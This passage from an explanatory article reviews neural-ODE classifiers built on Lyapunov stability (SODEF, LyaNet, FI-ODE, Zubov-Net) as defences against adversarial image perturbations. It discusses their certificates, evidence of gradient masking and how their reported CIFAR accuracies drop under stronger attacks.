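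The first penalty would not be enough on its own. If f were zero everywhere, every state would be a resting point, but a perturbation would never shrink.

Kang and colleagues prove that if the features fill a continuous region, they can't all be stable equilibria. Such an equilibrium attracts nearby points, so those points can't be equilibria themselves. Kang and colleagues instead use conditions that hold on average, which allow finitely many equilibria. To keep the equilibria of different classes apart, they fix the final linear layer in advance, with the class directions spread as widely as possible. For ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/9.

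In the first tests, SODEF appeared far more robust than a plain neural ODE. On CIFAR-10, under projected gradient descent (PGD) with perturbations of 0.1, SODEF kept 55.59 per cent accuracy and the plain neural ODE kept 3.21 per cent. On handwritten digits with perturbations of 0.3, the figures were 45.25 and 1.56 per cent. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where SODEF kept 79.10 per cent and the plain neural ODE 1.33 per cent. That test used AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and allowed each image to change by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

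None of this amounts to a certificate. The penalties are averages over training images, and nobody computed how far each resting point's attraction extends.

### LyaNet: the classification loss as a Lyapunov function

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, start every run from the same state, zero, and feed the image x into the equation throughout:

dz/dt = f(z, x, t).

Each image thus has its own equation, which can have a single equilibrium in the region of the right class. For any fixed image, having one equilibrium no longer conflicts with having many classes. Across images, the conflict remains as sensitivity to x, because the equilibrium has to move from one region to another as a cat picture gradually turns into a dog picture. The attack also becomes a persistent disturbance, so the gain term bounds its effect.

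For V, LyaNet uses the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the network gives the right class a probability of p. Training penalises any positive value of dV/dt + κV at sampled states and times. If the penalty were zero everywhere, V would decay at rate κ. An altered image adds a projected disturbance to dV/dt, with a limit of Lε for changes of up to ε. Here L is the largest slope of V times the most that f can change per unit of image change, so Lε is the product GLD from the theory of PSS. The comparison argument gives, at the final time 1,

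V(1) ≤ e^(−κ)V(0) + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)).

The label is correct whenever V(1) is below log 2 (0.69), because the correct class then has a probability above one half. With ten classes that start with equal scores, V(0) is log 10 (2.30). For κ = 1, the first term of the bound is already 0.85, so the bound doesn't guarantee a correct label. For κ = 3, the first term is 0.11, and the label is guaranteed to be correct under changes of 8/255 if L is at most 58.

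Adding the same number to every score changes the state but not this loss, so the loss is not strictly a dynamic projection, although Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as one. The argument still holds because the label depends only on V and can be determined without recovering the state from V.

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues do not report L for their trained networks, so the evidence for LyaNet comes from its accuracy under attack. Under PGD with changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.0 per cent, compared with 24.3 per cent for the same architecture with ordinary training. On pictures of clothing the figures were 53.7 and 22.1 per cent, but on CIFAR-100 they were only 8.9 and 7.2 per cent. A second version, for networks with many more state variables, did slightly worse than ordinary training under the same attack. The researchers suspect that its coarse time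 steps break the decay condition.

### FI-ODE: checking only the decision boundary

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, prove a weaker property. The state is a list of class probabilities, and

V = 1 − (probability of the right class − largest other probability).

The classifier picks the correct class wherever V is below 1. That region is forward invariant if V decreases everywhere on the decision boundary, where V = 1. The image again affects the dynamics throughout the run, so for image changes of up to ε, V has to decrease at a rate of at least Lε on the boundary, where L is defined as in LyaNet.

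With two classes, the boundary is the single state where both probabilities are one half. Suppose that, at this state, the clean image makes the correct class's probability rise at a rate of 0.2, and changing the image alters that rate by at most 3 per unit of change. Then every change smaller than 0.2/3, or about 0.067, leaves the region invariant.

With more classes, the boundary is a continuous set, and the proof has to cover all of it. Huang and colleagues place a grid of points on the boundary, check the condition at each one, and then bound how much its value can change between points. They restrict L during training to keep it small enough for a useful guarantee. For image classifiers, they calculate L by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, which is easy but often gives an overestimate. They report better certified robustness to Euclidean perturbations than earlier certified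 models based on differential equations. They used the same method to certify a neural controller for a simulated Segway.

### Gradients that the attack could not use

PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value. If the computed gradient is wrong or nearly zero, the attack can fail even though a harmful change exists, a problem called gradient masking. Contraction can cause it. For example, if the state in dz/dt = z − z³ starts at 0.5 and evolves for ten time units, the derivative of the endpoint with respect to the start is below 0.00000002. Yet moving the start down by just over 0.5 changes the endpoint's sign and flips the label.

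Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found gradient masking from another source in their own design. They replaced the first layer of a residual network with a neural ODE whose structure guarantees that small perturbations stay small. Without training on attacked images, the network kept 62.35 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 0.031, compared with 45.24 per cent for a comparable network trained on attacked images using TRADES.

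The numerical solver explains much of this. An adaptive solver chooses its time steps according to the state, so the steps shift as the attacker changes the image, which disturbs the gradient. When Huang, Yu and colleagues trained networks with fixed-step solvers, PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. That comparison isn't decisive, because a single coarse step can lose the stability of the exact equation. For dz/dt = −3z, one Euler step of length 1 multiplies the state by −2, whereas the true solution shrinks to 5 per cent of its initial value. Other attacks on the adaptive-solver network provide stronger evidence. An attack without gradients reduced its accuracy to 11.68 per cent, and a gradient attack on a different loss reduced it to zero. The TRADES network kept 65.97 and 39.77 per cent under the same two attacks.

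SODEF shows a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues made adversarial images for an ordinary residual network and tested SODEF on them. On CIFAR-10, these transferred images reduced its accuracy from 55.59 to 34 per cent. Kang and colleagues mention masking as a possible cause.

The CIFAR-100 result also depends heavily on the integration time T. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.33 per cent at T = 6 and 78.80 per cent at T = 8, almost entirely because two closely related gradient attacks succeeded less often. Stronger contraction or weaker gradients would explain this, and AutoAttack's gradient-free attack is too weak to distinguish between them. Used alone, it left even the undefended network with 84.52 per cent accuracy, which the full AutoAttack reduced to zero.

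### Later tests

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack, lists a SODEF layer on top of a large network trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy is 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack. Adding an attack transferred from the underlying network lowers this to 64.20 per cent. The underlying network alone reaches 66.56 per cent, so the stable layer adds no robustness that survives the transferred attack. In April 2026 the best entry, at 73.71 per cent, was an ordinary network trained on attacked images.

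Luo and colleagues retested LyaNet and compared it with their own Zubov-Net. Zubov-Net gives each class an equilibrium and a learned Lyapunov function, and predicts the class whose function has the lowest value. The table shows how the results on CIFAR-10 changed with a better attack.

| Classifier | Largest change | First attack | Accuracy (%) | Further attack | Accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
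| Stabilised first layer | 0.031 | PGD | 62.35 | Gradient-free | 11.68 | Huang, Yu and colleagues |
| SODEF | 0.1 | PGD | 55.59 | Transferred PGD | 34 | Kang and colleagues |
| SODEF on a robust network | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 71.28 | Transferred attack added | 64.20 | RobustBench |
| LyaNet | 16/255 | PGD | 55.16 | AutoAttack | 4.32 | Luo and colleagues |
| Zubov-Net | 16/255 | PGD | 59.37 | AutoAttack | 6.84 | Luo and colleagues |

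The PGD figures in the last two rows are hard to trust because an undefended residual network kept 51.97 per cent accuracy in the same test. On RobustBench, a normally trained network has 0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, even with changes half as large. Changes of 16/255 are also unusually severe. Under AutoAttack at that size, the best network that used only adversarial training kept 25.13 per cent accuracy, and Zubov-Net combined with TRADES reached only 25.81 per cent.

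An experiment by Luo and colleagues bears on whether more stability means more robustness. They let the Lyapunov functions fall faster than prescribed, which roughly doubled the average rate of decrease. Accuracy dropped from 90.74 to 89.81 per cent on unaltered images, and it also dropped under every noise and attack they tried.

### Proofs that do not rely on a failed attack

The masking objection does not apply to a certificate such as FI-ODE's, because the certificate covers every permitted change to the image, including those that no attack could find. The certificate is also useful when an image may already have been altered. If the attacker changed the image by at most ε, and the classifier certifies the same label for everything within ε of the altered image, then it would give the original that label too. However, the theorem concerns the exact solution of the differential equation,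 so the numerical solver's error must be bounded separately.

The conditions of a certificate should be checked as carefully as the attacks used to test a model. Luo and colleagues derive a safe radius for Zubov-Net that holds only if one of their training losses is zero. They also show that a zero loss would make the classes' regions of attraction disjoint. But they define each region as the states where 1 − e^(−V) is below 1, which is true wherever V is finite, so every region is the whole state space. The regions therefore overlap, the loss can't be zero, and the radius never applies.

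Certificates can also cover too weak an adversary. *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) uses control theory to bound the change in a network's output for all inputs, but only against an attacker who shifts every pixel by the same amount.

Proofs against stronger attackers have come with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench includes a small convolutional network, not a neural ODE, with a proof for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The proof covers 32.24 per cent of the test pictures, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64 per cent correct, so the network's robustness is unknown for at most 0.4 per cent of the pictures.
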